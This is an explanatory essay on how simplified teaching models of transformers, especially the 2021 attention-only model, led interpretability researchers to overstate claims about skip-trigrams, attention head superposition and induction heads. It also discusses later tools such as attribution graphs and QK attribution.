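# How simplified models of transformers have misled AI safety researchers

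## How a transformer works, and what the teaching model leaves out

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a piece of text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training sets the numbers that govern this computation, billions of them in a large model, but the engineers do not choose the procedure that results. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure. One of them, Neel Nanda, compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

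Much of this work comes from people concerned with AI safety. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) begin *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by observing that makers and users of large models keep discovering new behaviours, some of them harmful, years after training. They hoped that understanding the internals would explain such problems and perhaps help people anticipate problems in future models. Nanda's glossary describes a more ambitious hope, called "enumerative safety", that researchers could understand every feature a model represents and check the list for signs of, say, deception. Both hopes require an accurate account of the model in use.

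Most people in the field first learn how transformers work from a teaching model, which is a simplified version. Authors who want to explain or analyse transformers often leave out parts that make the algebra awkward. The best-known teaching model comes from the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Several false beliefs about real models stem from parts that it, or a similar simplification, left out. Other omissions did little harm.

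### One pass through the full model

Language models such as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, have a "decoder-only" design, in which each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Given the text "Mary lent John a book, so John thanked", a good model should favour "Mary" as the next word.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the models Elhage and colleagues trained. A token is often a word together with the space before it. Less common words can split when that space is missing. For example, " Ralph" is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. This token doesn't represent a word, but every later position can use information from it.

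An embedding matrix $W_E$ then maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector is the same for both occurrences of "John", so most models also encode position. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the embedding. Many later models use rotary encoding, which leaves the embedding unchanged and rotates vectors inside the attention calculation by an angle that depends on position.

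The vector at position $i$, written $x_i$, is the start of the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it in two steps:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(\text{norm}(x))_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x_i^{\text{mid}})).$$

Here "norm" is normalization, a rescaling that comes before each component's calculation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

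$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ numbers in $x$, the symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and training fixes the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Llama 2, a Meta model, is among those that use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

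$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}.$$

The division makes LayerNorm nonlinear. Setting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ aside, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 1, −1, −3) into roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), and it turns (6, 2, −2, −6) into the same vector. A linear function would have doubled the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically that subtracting the mean projects the vector onto a flat surface, and the division then places it on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$.

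Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them compute a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the normalized stream. The dot product of a query with a key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}.$$

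The number $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, often 64. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, proposes dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they may grow large when the vectors have many entries, which would push the softmax into regions where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

If three visible positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0 after that division, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The weights always sum to one (up to rounding), so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no position is relevant. In many models that weight goes to the first position, which researchers call an attention sink. The head's output is $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, the weighted sum of the values mapped back to full width by the fourth matrix. In the example, a head at "thanked" might put most of its weight on "Mary" and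 write into the stream a vector that favours "Mary" as the next word.

The MLP layer works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The model applies $g$, a nonlinear function such as GELU, to each entry of the intermediate vector, which is typically four times as long as the stream. At that length, the two MLP matrices have $8d^2$ weights in total, while the heads of one layer usually have $4d^2$. MLP layers therefore hold about two thirds of the weights in the layers of a standard transformer.

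After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. At the last position, this gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It is easy to leave that last normalization out of an explanation. Even Ferrando and colleagues, who carefully present the LayerNorm formula, write the logits as $W_U$ applied directly to the stream.

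### Splitting a head in two, and measuring what a part does

Two products of matrices say all there is to say about a head. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j,$$

and the same substitution turns the output into $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$, with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the heart of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_{OV}$ is the heart of the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the places it attends to. No one runs a model in this form, since the products are far bigger than the factors, but the form lets a researcher study the two questions apart.

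Elhage and colleagues justified the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with the patterns fixed at their recorded values. In a model that has only attention, and no normalization, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. Holding the patterns fixed is called freezing, and researchers also freeze the normalization scale $\sigma$. Their results describe the effect of a change when the patterns are frozen, but in an ordinary run the change may alter the patterns too.

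Direct logit attribution uses freezing to assign credit. The final stream is a sum of outputs, one from each component plus the embedding, so each component has a share in each logit. If component $c$ wrote the vector $f_c$ at the last position, and $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for the token $w$, then

$$\text{DLA}_c(w) = u_w \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{f_c - \mu(f_c)}{\sigma(x^{\text{final}})}\right).$$

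The divisor is computed from the whole stream in the actual run. The credits of all components add up to the logit, apart from a constant due to $\beta$. Ferrando and colleagues give a shorter version, $u_w \cdot f_c$, which omits the normalization.

Ablation removes or replaces a component's output and then runs the rest of the model. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with the same component's output on another input. The choice matters because zeros may put the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. Ablation also catches effects that direct logit attribution misses. For example, a head in an early layer might write only a marker that a later head needs to find "Mary". Direct logit attribution would give the early head almost no credit, even though ablating it would do a lot of damage. But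 ablation can also understate what a component normally does, because later components sometimes make up for the ablated one, as they did in experiments that Ferrando and colleagues cite.

### The reduced model of 2021

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with zero, one and two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. They wanted the simplest possible starting point and hoped to find patterns that would carry over to larger models. Their largest change was to leave out the MLP layers, which they called "a very dramatic simplification" and described as a major weakness of the work. They did so partly because earlier work on image-recognition networks had dealt with neurons, whereas attention heads raised new problems, and a model with only attention heads allowed an elegant treatment of them. They had also had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". A third of a real model's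 parameters are outside the MLP layers, but they warned that their method probably applied to a smaller share than that, since many heads interact with MLP layers.

They considered two other omissions "more superficial". One was biases, the constant vectors that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. A model without biases can reproduce one if the stream has an extra entry that always equals 1 and the column of weights that multiplies this entry contains the bias. In attention-only models, most biases also end up as a fixed addition to the logits. For example, a head's attention weights sum to one, so a bias on the values adds the same constant wherever the head attends. This argument is sound, and leaving out biases requires only some bookkeeping.

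"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also calls the omission of normalization superficial, but its argument only partly supports this. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, so the subtraction and the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can all merge with the weights of the next layer. The main text says LayerNorm can join the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". That scaling is $1/\sigma(x)$, which differs between positions and layers and depends on everything the stream contains. An appendix treats each scale as a weight on all the paths through that normalization, but concedes that researchers can then no longer easily compare paths that pass through different sets of layers. The paper also presents batch normalization as a likely replacement for LayerNorm, because it uses fixed averages after training and so merges completely, and suggests training future models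 with it.

Position is also mostly missing from the equations. Several competing position encodings existed, and any of them would have complicated the algebra. The paper does describe heads in its one-layer models that attend mainly by relative position, for instance to the current or previous token. Its attention formula also omits the constant factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, which $W_Q$ can absorb without changing the result.

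The paper therefore contains two simplified models, one described in the text and one that the authors trained, and they differ more than a quick reading suggests.

| Part | In the equations | In the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | Absent | Absent |
| LayerNorm | Ignored | Applied before every use of the residual stream |
| BOS token | No special role | Present at the start of the text |
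| Position | Mostly absent | Wave-shaped (sinusoidal) vectors, added only when computing queries and keys |

In return for the omissions, the whole model becomes a short sum. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, as a vector with a single 1 in it. The logits of a one-layer model are then

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

The first term depends only on the current token and captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Each remaining term is the contribution of one earlier token through one head. Its matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues interpreted these terms as skip-trigrams, rules by which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more or less likely. In two-layer models they found induction heads, which copy the token that followed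 an earlier occurrence of the current token.

An MLP layer breaks this expansion because its nonlinear function $g$ can't be multiplied out. LayerNorm is less of a problem in a one-layer model. The first normalization acts on bare embeddings, so it can be applied to each token's vector in advance and then ignored, as "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does for its skip-trigrams. This is exact because the paper's model never adds position vectors to the stream. GPT-2 adds them to the embeddings, so the scale would depend on the position as well as the token. The normalization before the unembedding remains in either case.

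### How the paper became the usual introduction

The circuits approach, which tries to explain a network as a set of small understandable mechanisms, developed in work on image models. Elhage and colleagues applied it to language models in a 2021 paper that supplied much of the vocabulary later authors use, including the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits. Ferrando and colleagues built their primer around the residual stream view. Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, put it first in his 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, and called it an "absolute classic". He cautioned that it somewhat overstates how fully anyone can understand tiny attention-only transformers, and advised readers to learn to code a basic transformer such as GPT-2 before reading it.

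University courses adopted it too. *Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Heidelberg University, covers the paper's preliminaries and its one-layer attention-only model. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), the notes for a course from David Bau's research group, makes the paper one of three central readings. The notes point out that the paper sets the MLP layers aside, and pair it with another that covers them. They are more relaxed about normalization, telling students "we can lightly ignore the layer norm when building intuition" because its weights fold into the next layer. That reason holds for $\gamma$ and $\beta$ but not for the division by $\sigma$, and the notes omit the paper's qualification "up to a variable scaling".

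### Telling an omission from an error

The mistake is to claim that the full model has a property that holds only when a part is left out. Leaving the part out is fine if the author says so. For example, in a model without normalization, what a head adds directly to a logit depends only on that head's output. In GPT-2 it also depends on the output of every other component, because layer normalization divides by a number computed from all of them together. Sometimes the author of the simplification makes this mistake, and sometimes a reader does, by treating an assumption made for convenience as a finding.

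Some errors in this literature have causes other than the parts a simplified model leaves out. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a diagram that showed too little interaction between the heads of their two-layer model. A bug in a linear algebra library they had written caused the error, so restoring MLP layers or normalization would not have fixed it.

The best evidence that a simplification misled researchers is their own correction, because they know the set-up in detail and gain little by conceding. A counterexample they accept is nearly as good. It might be a tiny transformer, with weights chosen by hand, for which their general claim fails. One such case refutes a universal claim but doesn't show how often trained models behave that way. Much the same is true of a theorem whose conclusion changes when someone restores the part the simplification left out.

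Controlled measurements fill that gap by estimating the size of the error. A researcher compares results with and without the part, keeping everything else as constant as possible. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed every LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models, with some further training to let the models adjust. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.03. That figure measures the effect of removing normalization and retraining the model, not the error an analyst makes by ignoring normalization in a model that still has it.

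The evidence is weakest when later researchers attribute an old result to the part the teaching model leaves out, but others, often the original authors, explain it differently. Such a dispute can show that a conclusion had less support than its authors believed, but seldom that it was false.

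## Attention described as fixed rules linking pairs of tokens

The logits of a one-layer attention-only model are a sum that looks like a list of rules. Elhage and colleagues described such a model as an ensemble of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens) and skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram can be written A … B → C, where A is the earlier token, B the current one and C the possible next one. They wrote that researchers can get the tables of both from the weights "without running the model". If the model were exactly such an ensemble, people could completely understand at least one kind of transformer by reading a very long list of rules.

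Describing attention as fixed rules linking pairs of tokens is inexact, because the weight a head gives to one token depends on all the other tokens it can see. A rule may therefore work in one text and do nothing in another. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made this point in 2023 with an example small enough to check by hand. Researchers ran into a related difficulty in 2025, when they diagrammed a large model's internal steps and could not tell from the diagrams why its heads attended where they did.

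### How to read a rule off the weights

A skip-trigram combines one entry from each of two tables. The QK table, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, lists the score the head gives to an earlier token A when the current token is B, for every pair of tokens. The OV table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, lists what the head adds to the logit of each possible next token C when it attends to A. If the QK entry for B and A and the OV entry for A and C are both large, the head appears to implement A … B → C.

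Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of their one-layer models for large entries and found many sensible rules. One head raised the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K". A head could also raise the logit of "alph" when " Ralph" appeared earlier and the current token was "R". Most heads mainly copied. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of the OV table, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree.

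The tables also explained some of the models' mistakes. A head writes the same thing whenever it attends to "keep", whatever the current token is, because its OV circuit receives only "keep". So a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such cases, which they called skip-trigram "bugs".

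When the attention patterns are frozen, each earlier token adds a fixed vector to the logits regardless of its neighbours, and the model does resemble what has been called "a giant linear regression". In an ordinary run, though, the softmax denominator includes the score of every visible token, so how much one token adds depends on the others.

The same QK entry can lead to very different attention weights, depending on the scores of the other tokens. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first position got a weight of 0.84. If the second score were 5, the first position's weight would fall to 0.12. If the second score stayed at 1 but the text contained a thousand more tokens with scores of 0, the first position's weight would fall to 0.02. In all three cases, the QK entry behind the score of 3 is unchanged.

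The 2021 paper acknowledges in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all possible source tokens, and its main text warns that QK entries for different current tokens aren't comparable. Even so, it concludes that "we can simply read off skip-trigrams" from the tables.

### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

Shlegeris's task has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and must predict the fourth. The answer is T if the string starts with AC or BD, and F if it starts with AD or BC, so knowing only one of the earlier letters leaves a 50% chance of either answer.

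Suppose a model consists only of bigrams and skip-trigrams. At Q, its logit for T minus its logit for F is a sum $u + v + k$, where $u$ depends only on the first letter, $v$ depends only on the second, and $k$ is whatever Q itself contributes. The sum must be positive for AC and BD and negative for AD and BC. Adding these requirements in pairs gives

$$(u_A + v_C + k) + (u_B + v_D + k) > 0,$$

$$(u_A + v_D + k) + (u_B + v_C + k) < 0.$$

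The left-hand sides are equal, so no choice of numbers works. The strings encode "exclusive or", a standard example of a function that a linear classifier can't learn.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. Only attention from Q matters. Head 1 gives a score of 100,000 to B, 0 to C and D, and −100,000 to A and to Q itself. Its OV circuit raises T when the head attends to C, raises F when it attends to D, and writes nothing for the other letters. If the string starts with B, B takes practically all the weight and the head adds nothing. If the string starts with A, the weight goes to C or D, and the head adds the correct answer. Head 2 is the same, but with A and B swapped in the scores and T and F swapped in the output, so it handles the strings that start with B.

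| Input | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 raises | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | T | A | nothing |
| ADQ | D | F | A | nothing |
| BCQ | B | nothing | C | F |
| BDQ | B | nothing | D | T |

This works because a head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on B reduces the weight on the other tokens. Reading the tables one entry at a time would lead to badly wrong conclusions. Head 1 contains the rule C … Q → T and head 2 contains C … Q → F, and their scores are equal, so the rules seem to cancel. The OV entries for B in head 1 are all zero, which makes B look irrelevant, yet head 1 contributes nothing whenever B is present.

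Longer rules don't solve the problem in general. A rule with two earlier letters, such as A … C … Q → T, would be enough for these four strings, but the softmax makes all the scores interact at once. Shlegeris pointed out that for any fixed rule length, some one-layer transformer, in some cases with only a single head, computes a function that rules of that length can't express. Shlegeris also expected that ordinary training would find the two-head solution fairly easily.

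It is much less clear how far one-layer models trained on real text depart from skip-trigrams. Shlegeris gave a hypothetical example of a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but shuts itself off in Python files by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Participants in a Redwood research programme examined trained models, which Shlegeris summarised as "somewhat but not excellently described" by bigrams and skip-trigrams. Shlegeris gave no figure and had seen no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation is useful in practice.

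### How two of the paper's authors replied

Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, accepted the example and called it clarifying. He saw it as a case of skip-trigrams competing for attention. He had known that they compete, but had not realized that competition could produce this behaviour. A head's scores resemble the affinities of proteins for a binding site, where a protein with a higher affinity can block another. The affinities are still correct, but anyone who uses them has to allow for blocking.

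Olah also denied that the paper meant to call individual skip-trigrams independent. He said that each "model" in its phrase "independent skip-trigram models" is a whole attention head. The paper's wording partly supports this. It says that the terms of the expanded sum "can be reasoned about independently", and each term except the bigram term is one head with its full attention pattern. Heads in the same layer add up without competing. But the comparison with a linear regression fails for the model as it runs, because in a regression no input can switch off another's coefficient. The complete tables and the softmax together determine everything a one-layer model computes, but it is a mistake to treat each large entry in the tables as a rule that holds in every text.

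Shlegeris concluded more broadly that researchers should not expect to understand a model from its weights without reference to the texts it receives. Olah agreed that such texts help, but was more worried about researchers relying too heavily on particular examples, because safety depends on what a model does in unfamiliar situations. Fixed rules linking pairs of tokens can help predict attention in those situations, which a record of past attention patterns can't do. In the early days of Anthropic, Olah had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. This soon produced partial explanations, but they failed on the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

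Nanda thought it clear that one-layer attention-only models do more than skip-trigrams, and listed some other things they presumably do:

- They weaken a rule with distance. "Keep … in → mind" is useful only when "keep" is nearby, and a head can lower its score for tokens further back.
- They rank rules, so that when one skip-trigram applies, another does not, much as in the four-string task.
- They control how much repetition matters. Suppose that only copies of A and the BOS token have any weight. With scores of 10 for A and 0 for BOS, one A already takes 99.995% of the weight, and a second copy changes almost nothing. With scores of 0 for A and 5 for BOS, one A gets 0.7% and two get 1.3% between them, so the effect is nearly proportional to the number of copies.
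- They detect the kind of text. Words such as "return" and "yield" are much more common in Python code than in most prose, and a head that attends to them can raise the logits of everything common in code.
- They use the previous token almost regardless of the current one. After "'t", for instance, it helps to know whether the word was "can't" or "don't".

Nanda called this a quick brainstorm and wasn't sure how much any of it would matter in practice.

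### Attention head superposition

A few months later, researchers at Anthropic ran into the same problem with their own toy model. Superposition is the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan suggested that something similar happens with attention heads. They trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance.

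They chose skip-trigrams that share an earlier token but need different outputs, for example 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, where each number stands for a token. They called these rules "OV-incoherent". A head that attends to 0 writes the same thing whether the current token is 1 or 2, as with "keep … in bay", so one head can't implement both rules without errors. When the data contained more incompatible rules than the model had heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. The team called this attention head superposition and concluded that studying a single head alone can be misleading.

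But two heads, a copying head and a negative copying head, can solve the task. One critic later raised this objection and credited Anthropic with having already reported it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes the method. Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the output that would be right if 0 had appeared earlier, so 1 leads to 4 and 2 leads to 5. If 0 is present, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what head 0 wrote.

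For the sequence 7, 0, 1, head 0 raises the score for 4 and head 1 has no effect, so the model predicts 4. For 7, 3, 1, head 0 raises the score for 4 and head 1 lowers it by the same amount, so every token is equally likely. The two heads can implement many such rules without error. The trained heads divided the work less cleanly, and each took on a subset of the rules. The update expresses new doubt about whether "attention head superposition" is the best description of the results.

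Head 1 uses the same method as the heads in Shlegeris's example, where attending to one token keeps a head from writing something else. The critic suspected that Anthropic's researchers had missed this method because they still thought of a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams. That is speculation, but it fits their set-up, which compared the number of incompatible rules with the number of heads. That comparison makes sense only if each rule acts by itself.

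Lauren Greenspan's follow-up toy model shows competition in trained heads more directly. Each input contained two signals from the set 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and ended in a fixed token. The model had to output a label for the pair. One of its two heads learned to attend to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other learned the reverse order.

If the signals are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. That can happen only when 2 is absent, so the head raises the labels for 3 with 1, 3 or 4, but not for 3 with 2. The second head attends to 4, which can happen only when 1 is absent, and raises the labels for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The label for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise. So the output a head produces from one token depends, in effect, on which other tokens are missing.

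Greenspan's study also called this superposition. The critic replied that one sufficiently wide head could do the whole task by attending evenly to the signals and having each signal raise the labels of every pair containing it. One of the study's authors agreed that it had used the word loosely, but noted that the model still tended to use its ranking method when the simpler one was available.

Better evidence for the general idea came later. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained an auxiliary network with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer from an 18-layer language model. In one version, a feature could move information through any mixture of heads, and in another, through only one head. At equal accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret. The researchers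 called this a "moderate update" in favour of attention superposition.

They also found signs that where a head attends is linked to what it copies. Features learned without regard to how heads move information were usually worse at predicting what an attention layer does. The QK and OV circuits are separate in the algebra, but Jermyn and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose methods that study them together.

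By then a different toy model, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread (Anthropic's series of interpretability papers and notes), had replaced the one from May 2023. Its task was to reproduce the output of five randomly generated heads using fewer than five. The older task, OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, stayed in use elsewhere. *Gated Attention Blocks* proposes a method for removing attention head superposition and tests it on that task.

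### What a frozen pattern hides

In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps a language model takes to produce its next token on a particular prompt. Most nodes are features, recognizable patterns in the model's activity such as "the name Sally", and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. To find the features, the researchers train transcoders, which stand in for the MLP layers and have only a few features active at a time.

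Attribution graphs also freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales. This makes the effects between features linear for a given prompt, so the arrows into a feature add up to its activity, as long as that is above the feature's activation threshold. Because the patterns are taken as given, the graph can't explain them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote that for many prompts this gap "renders attribution graphs useless".

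For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The graph therefore explains the prediction by the model's attention to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended there, which is the interesting question. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph linked the token "B" to the answer "B" but didn't show how the model had picked the right option.

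The graphs also add up the effects of all the heads, which hides differences between them. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly general features at "banana" feed into the judgement. They contribute to a feature for plausible properties in the first case and to a feature for discordant statements in the second, but those general features don't show why. Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carried the information in the two cases.

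### Explaining the scores

Their method, QK attribution, supplies some of what is missing. An attention score is a product of two residual stream vectors with $W_{QK}$ in between. If each vector is approximately a sum of features, the product expands into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\; v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{remaining terms}.$$

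Here $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f$ is its activity at the position doing the attending, and $b_g$ is the activity of feature $g$ at the position that might receive attention. The remaining terms involve constants and the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture. If the model normalizes the stream before the head reads it, Kamath and colleagues replace that step with a linear approximation. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion and notes that the factors $v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g$ depend only on the weights. Together, these factors form a new version of the 2021 QK table, with features in place of tokens.

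The method splits each arrow into shares, one per head, to show which heads matter for it. This is impractical in the original graphs, because information can pass through heads in several layers between two features, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the distance between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer of heads. With this change, however, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for one prompt.

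In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues stopped those heads from matching the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads matched a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of the right option.

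For the banana prompt, the researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and another set did so when it was wrong. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads matched was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

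These experiments also show how much freezing attention patterns can change the result of an intervention. In the "Aunt Sally" test, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. They think later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, and freezing their patterns prevents this.

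QK attribution explains scores, though, and the attention pattern also depends on how the softmax weighs those scores against each other. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score there is high or because the scores elsewhere are low. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to identify which competing positions mattered. Researchers have to look for those positions by hand, as in Shlegeris's four strings.

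### Work since then

Tools of this kind have since spread beyond Anthropic. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public website that draws graphs with attention nodes for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the group OpenMOSS. Selecting an attention node shows the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also explains attention scores, by dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into small interpretable parts, some of which represent categories of meaning.

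*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. Several heads shared one small component of the query weights, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. This supports the May 2023 warning about studying heads one at a time, even though the toy model behind that warning had a simpler explanation.

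Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model attend to fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, 90% of the total attribution in the retrained model came from, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. This leaves less competition to explain, but the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

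*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of QK attribution so far, applying it to individual heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku over a wide range of text. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second piece to the first. The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits, which suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested the years in order, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

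In another head, the tokens alone barely predicted where the head would attend. The head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, four correctly and one wrongly. In 98% of them, the country's name attended most to the wrong city. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when the current token was "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast".

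QK attribution traced this to a feature for Zambia at the word "a". An earlier head had written the feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. No table of token pairs could have predicted the link between "Ivory" and "a", because the link depended on what an earlier head had copied from elsewhere in the text.

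## Circuits found in small models and expected in large ones

Shlegeris's example involved a single layer of attention. In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use this mainly to form induction heads. They reported that large models also contain many induction heads, and called them a "central driver of in-context learning" at every size. In-context learning means using the prompt to improve predictions without changing the weights, for example by picking up a task from a few examples.

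"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" correctly describes the main mechanism of an induction head in two steps, but its account was incomplete even for the small model it studied. Larger models also learn tasks from examples mainly through a different kind of attention head. The small model's lack of MLP layers explains little of either problem. The account looked complete partly because of a software bug, and researchers overrated induction heads mostly because they used the same name for two different measures of in-context learning.

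### How an induction head works

The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so when a text that has already mentioned "Mr. Dursley" reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model has to predict what follows the second "urs".

At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends one place back and adds the identity of the token there to the current position's vector. The residual stream at "ley" then encodes both "ley" and the token before it, "urs". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" gives a high score to any position whose previous token was "urs", so it attends to "ley" and copies it, which raises the logit of "ley". If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the BOS token and does almost nothing.

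The algebra is short if one ignores normalization. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ contains $W_E t_j$, for the token itself, and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_{j-1}$, which the previous-token head added. The induction head's score for position $j$ therefore includes the term

$$t_i^{\top}\, W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\; t_{j-1}.$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$, and in an induction head it is large when they match. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the key. In Q-composition the output enters through the query, and in V-composition it enters through the value and changes what the later head copies.

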